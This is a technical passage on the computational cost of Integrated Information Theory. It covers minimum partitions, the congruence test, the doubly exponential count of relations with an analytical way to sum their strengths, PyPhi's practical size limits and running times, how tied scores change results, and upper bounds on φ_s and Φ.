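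Barbosa and colleagues report that for most mechanisms the minimum partition still has two parts, and that exceptions tend to arise when several inputs to the same unit counteract each other. In their example, two units of a three-unit mechanism push one purview unit in opposite directions. Cutting that purview unit off from the whole mechanism changes nothing, so the mechanism is reducible over that purview. But if every purview unit must stay attached to some part of the mechanism, every available cut makes a difference and the mechanism looks irreducible.

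That finding is for an earlier rule, which compared the losses without dividing by the number of connections. With the division, a partition into more than two parts can have the smallest loss even in very small systems. For the cause of AB over all three gates, the minimum partition has three parts. It leaves A with no connections to the purview and cuts B's connection to C. Its loss is 0.125 per connection, compared with 0.167 for the best cut into two parts. Two-part cuts are therefore a reasonable approximation for mechanisms, but an exact calculation can't rely on them.

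### The congruence test

A distinction's cause and effect must also agree with those of the whole complex on every unit they cover, which Albantakis and colleagues call congruence. They added this requirement in IIT 4.0, arguing that a system has to select a specific cause and effect, and that its components can't contribute states that contradict the selection.

Of the three gates' mechanisms, only A fails the test. Its two strongest causes tie with a score of 0.5, and both have C ON, while the whole has C OFF. A's effect scores 0.44, so without the test A would be a distinction exactly as strong as B.

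Testing whether a mechanism's best cause agrees with the whole takes little computation, since it only compares two lists of states. But the test can't run until the search has found that cause, and by then the program has already gone through the purviews and partitions.

Restricting the search from the start to states that agree with the whole would save time, but it can change the result. Each purview would have only one state to test, so each mechanism in a ten-unit complex would have 1,023 states on each side instead of 59,048. But the search for A would then select a weaker cause, all three gates OFF, with a score of 0.25, and A would enter the structure as a distinction. The actual rule excludes A because its strongest cause disagrees with the whole. The restriction also wouldn't remove the partitions, which account for most of the work.

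A program can legitimately make a smaller saving by searching for the effect first and skipping the search for the cause if the effect is reducible or inconsistent with the whole. This avoids evaluating half the purviews for that mechanism. Mechanisms that pass still need both searches, and a complex with a rich structure has many such mechanisms.

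## Computing the relations: doubly exponential numbers, and a sum that avoids listing them

The search for distinctions ends with a list of mechanisms, each with a cause, an effect and a strength, φ_d. Relations come from comparing these entries. Checking a single relation takes very little work, because it needs neither the transition table nor a search over partitions, but the step is difficult because there can be so many relations.

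### The strength of a relation

For each distinction, z is the set of all units in its cause and its effect, each with its state. For the mechanism AB in the three-gate system, the cause is all three gates OFF and the effect is B ON, so z has four members: A OFF, B OFF, C OFF and B ON.

In these terms, two or more distinctions are related if their z sets share a member, and the strength of the relation is

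φ_r = (number of members common to every z) × (smallest value of φ_d / |z| among the distinctions).

Albantakis and colleagues derive this formula by spreading each distinction's φ_d evenly over the members of its z. The loss from detaching a distinction from the relation is then its φ_d per member, multiplied by the size of the overlap. The smallest such loss determines the relation's strength, just as the least damaging way of taking apart a system or mechanism determines its strength. Finding the smallest loss takes one division per distinction.

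When a distinction is related to itself, φ_r is the number of units common to its cause and its effect, multiplied by φ_d / |z|.

The full definition also records how the distinctions overlap. Each one can take part through its cause, its effect or both, and each combination that overlaps is a "face" of the relation. A relation among h distinctions can therefore have up to 3^h faces, or nine for a pair. The overlap in the formula is defined as everything that lies on at least one face, but a program can compute it by intersecting the z sets, without going through the faces. This works because if a unit belongs to every z, one can pick a cause or an effect containing it from each distinction, and those picks make up a face. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, relies on a version of this result checked in Lean, a program that verifies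 every step of a proof.

### How many relations there can be

The definition doesn't limit which distinctions can go together. If one unit in one state belongs to every z in the structure, then every set of distinctions overlaps there, whatever its size. With n distinctions there are 2^n − 1 non-empty sets, and N units can have up to 2^N − 1 distinctions. The upper limit is therefore 2^(2^N − 1) − 1 relations:

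| Units | Most distinctions | Most relations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 127 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,767 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion |
| 6 | 63 | about 9.2 × 10^18 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10^307 |

A list that uses one bit per distinction to record which distinctions belong to each relation would take up about 8 gigabytes for five units and about 73 million terabytes for six. There are even more faces than relations. Four units allow at most 32,767 relations, but these could have about 1.07 billion faces in total.

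The three gates get close to the limit for the distinctions they have. Working from their transition table gives these six:

| Mechanism | Cause | Effect | φ_d | Members of z | φ_d per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | A, B, C OFF | B ON | 0.415 | 4 | 0.104 |
| AC | A, B, C OFF | A OFF | 0.415 | 3 | 0.138 |
| BC | A, B OFF | C OFF | 0.415 | 3 | 0.138 |
| B | A, B OFF | C OFF | 0.439 | 3 | 0.146 |
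| C | A, B OFF | A OFF | 0.439 | 2 | 0.219 |
| ABC | A, B, C OFF | A OFF, B ON, C OFF | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

Every row contains A OFF, so all 57 sets of two or more distinctions are relations. Three of the six distinctions (AC, C and ABC) are also related to themselves, which brings the total to 60 relations.

Larger networks usually stay much further below the limit. Albantakis and colleagues report 23 distinctions and 13,740 relations for a five-unit network, although 23 distinctions could form over eight million. The number of relations depends mostly on how many distinctions share the same unit in the same state. If 14 of the 23 did, they alone would form 16,369 relations, which is more than the reported total, so no more than 13 can. For their six-unit network with varied connections, the journal version of the paper gives 27 distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations, while the preprint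 gives 24 and about 600,000.

Mayeux proves a lower bound on the number of relations in a circle of N units, where N is at least eight and not a multiple of three. Each unit takes input from itself and the next two units, and turns ON if an odd number of the three are ON. When all the units are ON, every run of three or more neighbours is a distinction, and at least N²/8 of these runs share any given unit, so there are at least about 2^(N²/8) relations. The true number is much higher. For ten units, Mayeux's exhaustive calculation finds 71 distinctions, 56 of which share a given unit. These 56 alone form about 7.2 × 10^16 relations, too many to list, even though each unit has only three inputs.

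Mayeux conjectured that this family would show doubly exponential growth, but the conjecture is false because the only distinctions are runs of neighbours, and their number grows like N² instead of 2^N. Doubly exponential growth is therefore still only an upper limit, and it seems nobody has proved that any family of complexes reaches it. The proof that the conjecture is false holds for the 2023 version of the theory. Under the 2026 revision of φ_s by Mayner and colleagues, Mayeux's circles have a φ_s of zero because they are deterministic, so they aren't complexes.

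### Adding up φ_r without a list

Computing Φ requires the sum of all the φ_r values, and Albantakis and colleagues show how to calculate that sum from the distinctions alone.

The first step is to split each relation's strength, φ_r, among the units in its overlap. Since φ_r is the size of the overlap times the smallest φ_d per member, each shared unit contributes that smallest value. One can therefore take each unit in each state separately, add up the smallest values over all the sets of distinctions that share that unit in that state, and then add the results. A relation that overlaps on three units is counted three times, which is correct because its strength is three times the smallest value.

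Now take one unit in one state, and suppose that n distinctions contain it. Sort them by φ_d per member, from the lowest, r_1, to the highest, r_n. Any two or more of them form a relation. The weakest distinction sets the minimum in every relation it belongs to. Each of the other n − 1 distinctions can be in or out, which gives 2^(n − 1) sets, and removing the one where the weakest is alone leaves 2^(n − 1) − 1. Among the sets without the weakest, the next one up sets the minimum in 2^(n − 2) − 1 relations, and so on. The contribution of this unit in this state is

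r_1 × (2^(n − 1) − 1) + r_2 × (2^(n − 2) − 1) + … + r_n × (2^0 − 1).

The last term is always zero, because the strongest distinction is never the minimum of a larger set. The total is the sum of these contributions over every unit and state, plus the self-relations, which are added one by one.

For example, suppose three distinctions share a single unit, and their values of φ_d per member are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The weights are 3, 1 and 0, so the sum is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Listing the four relations gives the same answer:

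| Distinctions in the relation | φ_r |
|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 |
| All three | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.5 |

The same method works for the three gates. All six distinctions contain both A OFF and B OFF, so for each of these states the weights are 31, 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0, and the contribution is 6.918. C OFF is in five distinctions and contributes 3.086. B ON is only in AB and ABC, and contributes 0.104. These contributions sum to 17.026, and the three self-relations add 0.858, for a total of 17.884. This matches PyPhi's result of 17.88.

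For a complex of ten units, the sum covers at most 20 combinations of unit and state, because the cause and the effect of the whole complex each fix one state per unit. At most 1,023 distinctions share each combination, so the sum has at most about 20,000 terms, compared with up to 9 × 10^307 relations. With eleven or more units, the weights can exceed the largest value ordinary floating-point arithmetic can represent, so a program needs logarithms or very long integers.

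Counting the relations takes slightly more work than adding up their strengths. A set that overlaps on three units should now count only once, so one has to correct for the repeats by adding the sets that share each single unit, subtracting those that share each pair, adding back those that share each triple, and so on. For ten units this could involve about a million terms. PyPhi has one class for relations that it lists individually and another for the analytical method. Both can return the number of relations and the sum of their strengths.

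The weights also make it unsafe for an approximation to leave out a distinction just because its φ_d is small. The weakest distinctions get the most weight, since they set the minimum in the largest number of relations. For example, admitting the three gates' mechanism A with its weaker, congruent cause would add a distinction with a φ_d of just 0.25. It would set the minimum in every relation it joined, and Φ would rise by 10.25, from 21.01 to 31.26.

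Ties can also change the result. In the table above, C's cause is A and B both OFF, but B and C both OFF has the same score, 0.5. Choosing the second raises Φ from 21.01 to 24.40, because C OFF then belongs to all six distinctions. Albantakis and colleagues suggest settling such ties in favour of the higher Φ, but their published value, 21.01, matches the other choice. Mayeux defines Φ as the largest value over all the permitted choices. If many mechanisms have ties, finding that value requires a further search over combinations of choices, of which there are about a million for 20 mechanisms with two options each.

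### What a compressed description keeps

Once the distinctions are known, Φ is fairly easy to compute. But IIT identifies the quality of an experience with the Φ-structure, and Φ is only the total of that structure. Listing every relation in the structure is impossible for most systems with more than a handful of units, and drawings of such systems omit nearly all the relations. The figures in Albantakis and colleagues show only relations between two or three distinctions. Mayeux's ten-unit circle has at least 7.2 × 10^16 relations, of which at most 59,640 are of those sizes.

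The cause-effect structure can be written down much more briefly as a list of distinctions, plus the rule that any set of them with a common unit in a common state is a relation, with φ_r given by the formula. Ten units have at most 1,023 distinctions. Each takes 30 bits for the mechanism, cause and effect and perhaps 64 for φ_d, so the whole record fits into about 12 kilobytes. The states take almost no space, because every distinction has to agree with the cause and effect states of the whole system.

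This description loses no information. To check whether 40 particular distinctions form a relation, one can intersect their z sets and get the overlap, the faces and the strength. To measure how much Φ depends on one distinction, one can compute the total with and without it. The strongest relation among two or more distinctions can be found by checking only the pairs, because adding a distinction never enlarges the overlap or raises the minimum.

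Explaining particular features of experience probably doesn't require writing down the whole structure. Grasso and colleagues' account of visual space, for example, depends on which spots include, overlap or merge into others, and one can look up such patterns a few distinctions at a time.

Relations count towards Φ even though they follow entirely from the distinctions. Albantakis and colleagues argue that only a relation can capture how two distinctions overlap, and that a distinction with a larger mechanism can't replace it. This is a reason to treat relations as parts of the structure, but it doesn't make them extra data. The distinctions themselves follow from the transition table and the present state, which are therefore an even more basic description of the whole structure. But computing the distinctions from the table requires the huge search described earlier, whereas computing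 any particular relation from the distinctions takes almost no time.

Compression is limited because the number of distinctions can still grow exponentially with the number of units. Forty units could have 1.1 trillion distinctions, and the record would take up about 25 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard drives if anyone could compute it. A hundred units could have about 10^30 distinctions, too many to store.

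A regular system may allow a far shorter description than a full list of its distinctions. The distinctions of Mayeux's circle are the runs of three or more neighbours, and their strengths depend only on their length: 1/4 for three units, 1/2 for four to N − 2, 3/2 for N − 1 and 4 for the whole circle. Exhaustive calculations for circles of 8, 10, 11 and 13 units found no other distinctions, and Mayeux outlines an argument for all sizes. This description depends on every unit following the same rule, so a network of neurons with irregular connections can't be summarised in the same way.

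### What is known to be hard

Albantakis and colleagues write that "multiple, nested combinatorial explosions" rule out an exhaustive analysis of realistic systems, and they count the relations as one of these explosions. They are right in practice, but people can mean quite different things when they call IIT intractable.

The known exact methods that work for any system take too long, because they search through a number of candidates that grows exponentially or faster. Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2017), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, give this as the reason why IIT is difficult to apply to real neural data. They also used submodularity (roughly, diminishing returns), a property of some measures of integration, to find the best partition without trying them all. So a large number of candidates doesn't prove that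 a problem is hard. For example, there can be doubly exponentially many relations, yet for ten units their total can be computed from only about 20,000 terms.

The size of the output is a firmer obstacle, because a program that prints a list needs at least one step for every item, whatever its algorithm or hardware. Writing out the relations for Mayeux's circles therefore takes at least about 2^(N²/8) steps. If the number of relations in some complexes comes near the general upper limit, listing them would take doubly exponential time. The only ways to avoid this are to compress the structure or to compute something less than the full structure.

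The remaining question is whether computing φ_s and Φ is hard in the formal sense. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to such a problem. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, so the answer depends on how the system is described. A full transition table for N units has N × 2^N entries, and the roughly 2 × 4^N pairs of mechanisms and purviews are only about the square of the table's size. But if each unit has three inputs, the network can be described in just 8 lines per unit, and the same search is exponential in the length of that description.

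Scott Aaronson posed the problem for compact descriptions in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* in 2014. He conjectured that even approximating Φ is NP-hard, including for networks in which each unit depends on only a fixed number of others. He also presumed that calculating it exactly is #P-hard, for the uninteresting reason that calculating entropy is #P-hard. He proved neither claim. His Φ was also an older quantity, based on entropy and on splits into two parts, so a proof would not automatically apply to φ_s or to the Φ of IIT 4.0. He joked that nature would have to solve an NP-hard problem to decide which systems are conscious. This is a weak objection to the theory, since a system can have a property without anything calculating it, and Aaronson says he rejects IIT for other reasons.

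No proof seems to have been published that computing φ_s or the current Φ is NP-hard or #P-hard. It would not be surprising if they were, because some of the steps contain problems known to be hard. If a logical formula with many inputs describes a unit, finding how often random inputs turn it ON means counting the formula's solutions, which is the standard #P-hard problem. Units with few inputs avoid this difficulty, but finding a past state that could have led to the current one can still be hard. If every unit is an OR gate with three inputs, some of them reversed, and all the gates are now ON, the past state must satisfy every gate's condition at once. Finding such a state is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-hard.

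These examples are not a proof, which would also have to show that the value of φ_s or Φ determines the answer to the computationally hard problem. For Φ, the proof would have to locate the difficulty in finding the complex, finding its distinctions or settling ties among them, because the relations can be summed quickly once the distinctions are fixed.

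## How large a system the PyPhi software can analyse

Most exact results in IIT come from PyPhi, a free Python package maintained by Tononi's group. Mayeux credits it with nearly every current structural insight and puts the limit of exact evaluation at "roughly a dozen units". Mayner and colleagues gave a similar limit for IIT 3.0 in their 2018 description of the software, but their timings suggest that it holds only for networks whose wiring makes them easier to analyse.

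### What goes in and what comes out

The user supplies a TPM, the system's present state and, optionally, a connectivity matrix, which records which units connect to which. Without the matrix, PyPhi assumes that any unit may influence any other, which is safe but slow. Mayner and colleagues warn that an incorrect matrix can produce wrong results, because PyPhi skips calculations that missing connections make unnecessary. PyPhi rejects a TPM if the units' next states are not independent given the present state. By default, it also rejects a present state that no earlier state could have produced.

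PyPhi's walkthrough of the three gates uses a separate function for each step of the calculation. The first returns φ_s, the system's cause and effect states, and the minimum partition, and the last returns the complete Φ-structure. A user can stop after any step, or study a single mechanism in a system too large to unfold.

Inside these functions are loops that follow the definitions of the theory closely. For five units that may all influence one another, an exhaustive search makes this many passes:

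| Loop | Repeated for | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate systems | the network | 31 |
| System partitions | each candidate | up to 1,061 |
| Mechanisms | the complex | 31 |
| Purviews | each mechanism | 62 |
| Mechanism partitions | each mechanism and purview | up to 48,001 |
| Relations | the list of distinctions | up to about 2.1 billion |

PyPhi's documentation lists a separate setting for running each of these six loops on several processor cores. The relations loop runs only when PyPhi lists the relations one by one, which it does by default. The user can switch to the analytical sum, which is the only practical choice for a structure with many relations.

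Memory can also run out. PyPhi saves a lot of time by storing the probability distributions it has already computed. According to the documentation, these can fill a computer's memory when the network is large, so by default PyPhi limits the stored results to half of it.

### The 2018 running times

Mayner and colleagues put the cost of a full IIT 3.0 analysis at the order of n × 53^n for n units, and the practical limit at about 10 to 12 units. They also timed the search for the complex in rings of noisy majority gates, where each gate tends to follow the majority of its inputs and neighbours influence each other in both directions. They used 32 cores. The first three rows below are their measurements, and the others are extrapolations:

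| Gates in the ring | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1 second | measured |
| 5 | about 16 seconds | measured |
| 7 | about 2.75 hours | measured |
| 8 | about 3 days | extrapolated |
| 10 | about 5 years | extrapolated |
| 12 | about 3,000 years | extrapolated |

Going from five gates to seven multiplies the time by about 620, a factor of roughly 25 per added gate, and the extrapolation assumes that this rate continues. Two measurements are a weak basis for that assumption, and the real times could well be longer. From three gates to five the factor was only 4 per gate, probably because start-up time made up most of the shortest runs, so the rate may not have levelled off by seven gates. The formula n × 53^n implies a factor of about 60 per gate, at which the twelve-gate ring would take about 225,000 years.

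On either estimate, nobody could have analysed a twelve-gate ring. Yet a ring is fairly sparse, because each gate has only two inputs, whatever the ring's size. The limit of 10 to 12 units must therefore apply to networks whose wiring lets PyPhi skip much more of the search, or to users who want only part of the analysis. Mayner and colleagues say that running times vary substantially with the network.

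Faster hardware raises the limit only slightly. If each added unit multiplies the work by 25, a computer a thousand times as powerful can handle about two more units.

### Why the old timings don't carry over

IIT 4.0 no longer repeats the search for distinctions after every system cut, and it also uses a much faster calculation inside the loops. IIT 3.0 compared whole probability distributions using the earth mover's distance: the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if they were piles of earth. The general method for computing this takes on the order of n × 8^n steps for a purview of n units. PyPhi had a faster method for effects, but not for causes. IIT 4.0 compares only the probabilities of a single state before and after the cut.

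However, IIT 4.0 has many more partitions to test. Assuming a million cuts per second, computing the distinctions would take about 12.5 hours for an eight-unit complex, about a month for nine units and six years for ten. These estimates come from counting cuts, and PyPhi's real speed could be quite different.

Measured running times would show how large a system PyPhi can analyse under IIT 4.0, but none seem to have been published. PyPhi's repository includes a command for running performance benchmarks, but its front page gives no results. A table of running times for a few standard networks, with the hardware and settings stated, would be easy to produce and would replace an estimate that is eight years old and describes a different calculation.

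### The software in 2026

Anyone who installs PyPhi in the usual way gets version 1.2.0, which implements the older IIT 3.0. It was still the newest packaged release in June 2026, when it was almost seven years old, according to *Recent Releases of pyphi* on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The front page of PyPhi's documentation presents IIT 4.0 as the latest version of the theory, but gives the command for the packaged release as the way to install the "latest stable release", so a newcomer could easily compute an IIT 3.0 value while reading IIT 4.0 documentation.

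The code for IIT 4.0 is in the development version, which users have to install from the repository. In July 2026 PyPhi's README called this the 2.0 line and listed several features that bear on size:

- It can compute upper bounds on Φ and its components without the full search.
- It can analyse macro units.
- It can estimate a TPM from observed state transitions, along with the uncertainty of the estimate.

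The last of these doesn't remove the need for interventions. Mayner and colleagues cautioned in 2018 that a TPM derived from recordings may not meet the assumptions of the analysis.

The development version also supports the 2026 revision of φ_s. Tanabe used it in October 2026 to check the formula for rings of noisy copying units, at 101 levels of reliability for rings of two and three units and at selected levels for rings of four and five. The formula and PyPhi differed by at most about 10^-15, which is rounding error. The agreement is good evidence that the software computes φ_s correctly for small symmetric systems, but the check doesn't test the search for distinctions or relations.

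There is some reason to want such tests. An early 2026 developer guide in PyPhi's repository says the project "has not been carefully maintained recently" and lists tests of complete IIT 4.0 calculations among the work still needed. Development has probably picked up since then, as the repository's front page showed 4,791 commits (recorded code changes) in April and 6,192 in July.

Results also depend on the settings. According to the documentation, any single unit has a Φ of zero by default, although the 2023 theory gives gates A and B a φ_s of 1 each. The documentation explains this setting in terms of the older measure, so anyone searching for complexes would need to check how it affects φ_s. A published value is hard to reproduce unless the paper states the settings and the versions of the theory and software.

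### The sizes of published analyses

Published IIT 4.0 calculations are mostly for very small systems, and the larger ones tend to cover less of the procedure:

| Work | Units | What it computed |
|---|---|---|
| Albantakis and colleagues | 3, 5 and 6 | Distinctions, relations and Φ |
| Onoda | 4, each pooling several neurons | Φ |
| Tanabe | 2 to 5 | φ_s of the whole system |
| Marshall, Grasso and colleagues | 8 | φ_s of all 255 candidates |
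| Mayeux | 8, 10, 11 and 13 | All the distinctions of a regular circle |

If all the units in the eight-unit network could influence one another, testing every candidate would take about 1.3 million cuts. Finding the distinctions of an eight-unit complex would take about 45 billion, so an analysis that stops at φ_s can include a few more units.

Mayeux analysed a circle of thirteen units, well above the size that would seem feasible from the ring timings. Mayeux checked all 8,192 sets of units and found 131 distinctions, but used a criterion specific to this circle. Because every unit follows the same exclusive-or rule, one can tell from the wiring whether a mechanism has an irreducible cause and effect. This avoids most of the search over purviews and partitions, so the result gives little indication of how PyPhi would perform on an irregular network of thirteen units.

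With Mayeux's values for the ten-unit circle, the analytical sum has only a few hundred terms and gives a Φ of about 3.6 × 10^16.

Researchers have also analysed a 117-unit model of a computer, which has far too many subsets for an exhaustive search.

All of these systems are far smaller than a brain region. Onoda's Φ values describe the pooled units, not the neurons, and even a perfect calculation would not show whether pooling had preserved the causal structure relevant to the theory.

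### When a finished calculation has more than one answer

Even a completed exact search may not give a unique answer, because several options can tie for the best score. In IIT 3.0, the choice between tied options could change the value of Φ.

In a system made of an AND gate and an OR gate, each with inputs from both and both OFF, three cause purviews tie for the AND gate as a mechanism: the AND gate itself, the OR gate, and the two together. The choice among them changes the distance between the intact and the cut structure, which was Φ in IIT 3.0. There are 81 combinations of choices for the intact system and 9 for each of the two cuts. Together they produce 83 different values that all satisfy the definition of Φ, and one of them is zero. IIT 3.0 therefore did not determine even whether this pair of gates was conscious.

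Published results had the same problem. A three-unit part of a yeast cell-cycle model has a published Φ of 0.09, but the definition allows 244 values between 0 and 0.83. Of ten published values for systems of up to four units, only the one for a simple photodiode is unique, and in three cases the permitted values include zero. When two purviews tied, PyPhi could be set to choose the smaller or the larger, but if they were the same size it kept whichever it had examined first. The published value could therefore depend on the order in which PyPhi examined the purviews.

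IIT 4.0 removes the worst consequence because φ_s no longer depends on the distinctions. The choice of purview for a mechanism therefore does not change the φ_s values or the complex.

When partitions tie, the one with the larger absolute loss determines φ_s. In Tanabe's two-unit ring, cutting one connection and cutting both give the same loss per connection. With a reliability of 0.75, the absolute loss is 0.33 for one connection and 0.66 for both, so the rule doubles φ_s. Any remaining ties, as with the three gates, don't affect φ_s because the tied partitions give the same value.

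Two overlapping candidate systems can also tie for the highest φ_s. Neither is then a complex, because a complex must have a strictly higher φ_s than every set that overlaps it. This answer is definite but perhaps odd, since a very small change in either system could make it a complex.

Ties between purviews are harder to settle. By default, PyPhi chooses the purview with the highest φ, which doesn't help if the tied purviews have the same φ. The congruence test eliminates some of them, but gate C's two tied causes remain. For that tie, the walkthrough's output is the lower Φ, whereas Albantakis and colleagues suggest the higher one. The software can therefore return a number that the theory's rule would not select, even for its standard example.

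Always choosing the highest Φ, as Mayeux's definition does, makes the value of Φ unique, but not always the structure. Suppose that swapping two units leaves a network and its state unchanged, and that a mechanism has two tied causes, one over each of those units. The two choices lead to mirror-image structures with exactly the same Φ, so the rule doesn't determine which one to use. Someone who cares only about the quantity of consciousness can ignore this, but IIT identifies an experience with one particular structure, so its defenders need either a further rule or an argument that the two structures amount to the same experience. The original objection is therefore answered for φ_s and, if one applies the rule consistently, for Φ, but only partly for the Φ-structure.

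Exact ties are most common in idealised logic gates, whose probabilities are simple fractions. In a noisy physical system, two scores will rarely agree to 13 decimal places, PyPhi's default precision. But near-ties cause a similar difficulty. If two causes have almost the same φ, a tiny change in the TPM can change which one is selected, and many relations with it. For gate C, selecting the other cause would raise Φ by about 16 per cent. When the TPM is estimated from experiments, sampling error alone could determine which cause is selected.

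## Exact results that avoid the full search

One can prove some values of φ_s and Φ without trying every subset and partition. These proofs rely on something known in advance about the system, such as missing connections or units that all follow the same rule. Several of them hold for systems of any size.

### What the wiring alone decides

A candidate system of two or more units can have a positive φ_s only if it is strongly connected, meaning that every unit can be reached from every other by following the direction of the connections. If it is not, some part of the system receives no connections from the rest. One of the partitions that IIT considers cuts only the inputs from the rest to that part. Since there are none, replacing them with noise changes no probabilities, and the loss is log₂(1) = 0. No partition can have a lower relative loss, so φ_s is 0. Cutting only the outputs of a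 part that sends nothing to the rest gives the same result.

Mayner and colleagues proved this rule for IIT 3.0 in 2018, and PyPhi uses it to discard candidates before calculating anything. Proving it for IIT 3.0 required showing that the cut left the entire cause-effect structure unchanged, while for IIT 4.0 it is enough to show that the probability of one state stays the same.

Standard algorithms find the strongly connected parts of a network in a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of units and connections, which is feasible even for a circuit with millions of units. Every complex of two or more units must lie within one of these parts. A network without feedback between units has no strongly connected part larger than one unit, so every candidate with more than one unit has a φ_s of 0. A single unit can still be a complex if it is connected to itself.

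Strong connectivity doesn't guarantee a positive φ_s. In the three-gate system, all three pairs are strongly connected, yet each has a φ_s of 0.

A similar rule eliminates purviews. Suppose a mechanism consists of two groups of units, X₁ and X₂, and its effect purview consists of Y₁ and Y₂. If X₁ has no connections to Y₂ and X₂ has none to Y₁, the partition that pairs X₁ with Y₁ and X₂ with Y₂ cuts no connections, so the mechanism is reducible over that purview. The rule also applies if Y₂ is empty, so a mechanism is reducible over any purview to which one of its units has no connections. For causes, the same rule holds with the connections reversed.

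This is why only the single units have distinctions in the one-way ring of six units that Albantakis and colleagues analysed. Each unit has only one output, so any mechanism of two or more units splits in this way over every purview. The wiring alone rules out 57 of the 63 possible mechanisms.

### One partition as a proof

The connectivity rule is a special case of a more general argument. IIT takes the smaller of the cause-side and effect-side losses, so if a single partition causes no loss on at least one side, φ_s is 0 and the other partitions need not be tested.

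A partition that causes a small loss gives an upper bound on φ_s, but the bound is not the loss itself. In the three-gate system, a one-way cut between one gate and the other two loses 1, yet φ_s is 2, because the minimum partition cuts more connections and loses more in total. Testing one partition shows only that the minimum partition's loss per connection is no higher. Since no partition of n units cuts more than n(n − 1) connections,

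φ_s ≤ n(n − 1) × (loss across the tested partition) / (connections it cuts).

For the one-way cut of the three gates this gives 6 × 1/2 = 3, which is correct but loose.

Cuts that divide a system evenly give the tightest bounds on φ_s. A one-way cut between two equal halves covers n²/4 possible connections, so φ_s is less than four times the loss from that cut. Cutting the inputs to a single unit covers only n − 1 possible connections, so φ_s could be as much as n times the loss.

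One of the examples in Marshall and colleagues has two strongly connected pairs of units with weak connections between them. Separating the pairs completely cuts eight connections and loses 0.148, which proves that φ_s is at most 12 × 0.148 / 8, or 0.22. Anyone who only needed to know whether φ_s was below 0.25 could stop there, without testing the other 149 cuts. (This cut happens to be the minimum partition, so the actual φ_s is 0.148.)

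The wiring alone can also bound the loss. Cutting a connection that doesn't exist changes nothing, so the loss can't exceed the number of real connections cut. Suppose a thousand units are split into two halves, with only three connections from one half to the other. Cutting that direction covers 250,000 possible connections, but the loss is at most 3, so φ_s is at most 999,000 × 3 / 250,000, or about 12, whatever the units do.

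Such a bound rules out the thousand units as a complex only if some overlapping set has a φ_s at least as high as the bound. Researchers have used this kind of argument on the 117-unit model of a computer.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss across a nearly minimal partition is an unsafe estimate of φ_s. It studies small networks in which a tiny change makes a different partition the minimum one. If the new partition cuts a different number of connections, φ_s jumps. In one network of four noisy units, φ_s is 1.13 when four partitions tie. Making one unit less reliable by any amount, however small, lowers φ_s to 0.33.

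These jumps are common. He and colleagues varied 400 random networks in random directions and found 849 jumps, nearly all of which changed φ_s by 25 to 100 per cent. They also proved that jumps occur in networks without ties or symmetry. A partition can therefore give a badly wrong value for φ_s even when its loss per connection is within a fraction of a per cent of the minimum. The upper bound is safer, because the lowest loss per connection changes smoothly as long as the system's cause and effect states stay the same.

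### Upper limits on φ and Φ

The most a partition can lose is the number of connections it cuts, so φ for a mechanism over a purview is at most the number of possible connections between them. With three units in the mechanism and four in the purview, it can't exceed 12. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi add up these limits over all the mechanisms in a system of N units and find that the φ_d values can total no more than

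(N² / 2) × 2^N.

This comes to 36 for three units, whereas the three gates have a total of 3.12.

No system with more than one unit reaches this limit, because if a mechanism reaches its maximum over a purview, no larger mechanism that contains it, and no smaller one inside it, can reach its own maximum over a purview that shares any of the same units. Suppose C is an AND gate with inputs A and B, both ON. Together they make C certain to turn ON, compared with a probability of 1/4 by chance. Cutting both connections therefore gives a φ_e of 2, the maximum for two connections. But A alone makes C turn ON only half the time, so its φ_e is 0.5 × log₂(2) = 0.5 instead of its maximum of 1. In other systems, the smaller mechanisms reach their maximum and the larger ones do not. If every unit copies itself without error, each single unit has the maximum φ_e of 1, and every larger mechanism has 0.

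A relation is never stronger than its weakest distinction, and no φ_d can exceed N². Since there are at most about 2^(2^N) / 2 relations, the limit on their combined strength grows like N² × 2^(2^N). For six units this limit is on the order of 10^20, whereas the six-unit network of Albantakis and colleagues has a Φ of only several thousand, so the limit is too loose to reveal much about any particular system. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi use it mainly to show how fast Φ might grow, and to argue that dense, regular grids are better candidates for a high Φ than random networks.

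For φ_s, the limit under the 2023 formula is the largest number of connections a partition can cut, n(n − 1). The revised formula of Mayner and colleagues implies a much lower one. Let p again be the probability of the effect state. Its probability by chance is an average over 2^n present states, one of which is the actual state, so it is at least p / 2^n. Intrinsic specification is therefore at most p × n, while intrinsic differentiation is −log₂(p). Since φ_s can't exceed either, the highest it could possibly be is the value at which they are equal:

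| Units | Limit on φ_s, 2023 formula | Limit on φ_s, revised formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 90 | 2.19 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 7.13 |

He and colleagues, whose values fit the revised formula, give 1.21 as the largest possible φ_s for four units, so the limit of 1.46 is fairly tight there. Large systems therefore can't win the competition between candidates by a wide margin, since a thousand units can have a φ_s only a few times higher than a good system of four.

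### A symmetric system with few partitions to test

To find out how closely real systems can approach the limits, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi designed systems in which every mechanism of a chosen size K fully determines its own next state. If all N units are ON and are to stay ON, any K of them must be enough to keep themselves ON, whatever the others do. Each unit must therefore stay ON whenever it and at least K − 1 others are ON. It should turn OFF in every other case to make cuts as damaging as possible.

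With three units and K = 2, a unit stays ON if it and at least one other unit are ON. When AB is both the mechanism and the purview, there are nine possible cuts. One cut removes the two connections between A and B, leaving each unit only its connection to itself. Each unit then stays ON with probability 3/4, so the loss is 2 × log₂(4/3), or 0.83. That is 0.42 per connection removed, lower than for any other cut. The φ_e of AB over itself is therefore 0.83, far below the limit of 4 that applies to AB on its own.

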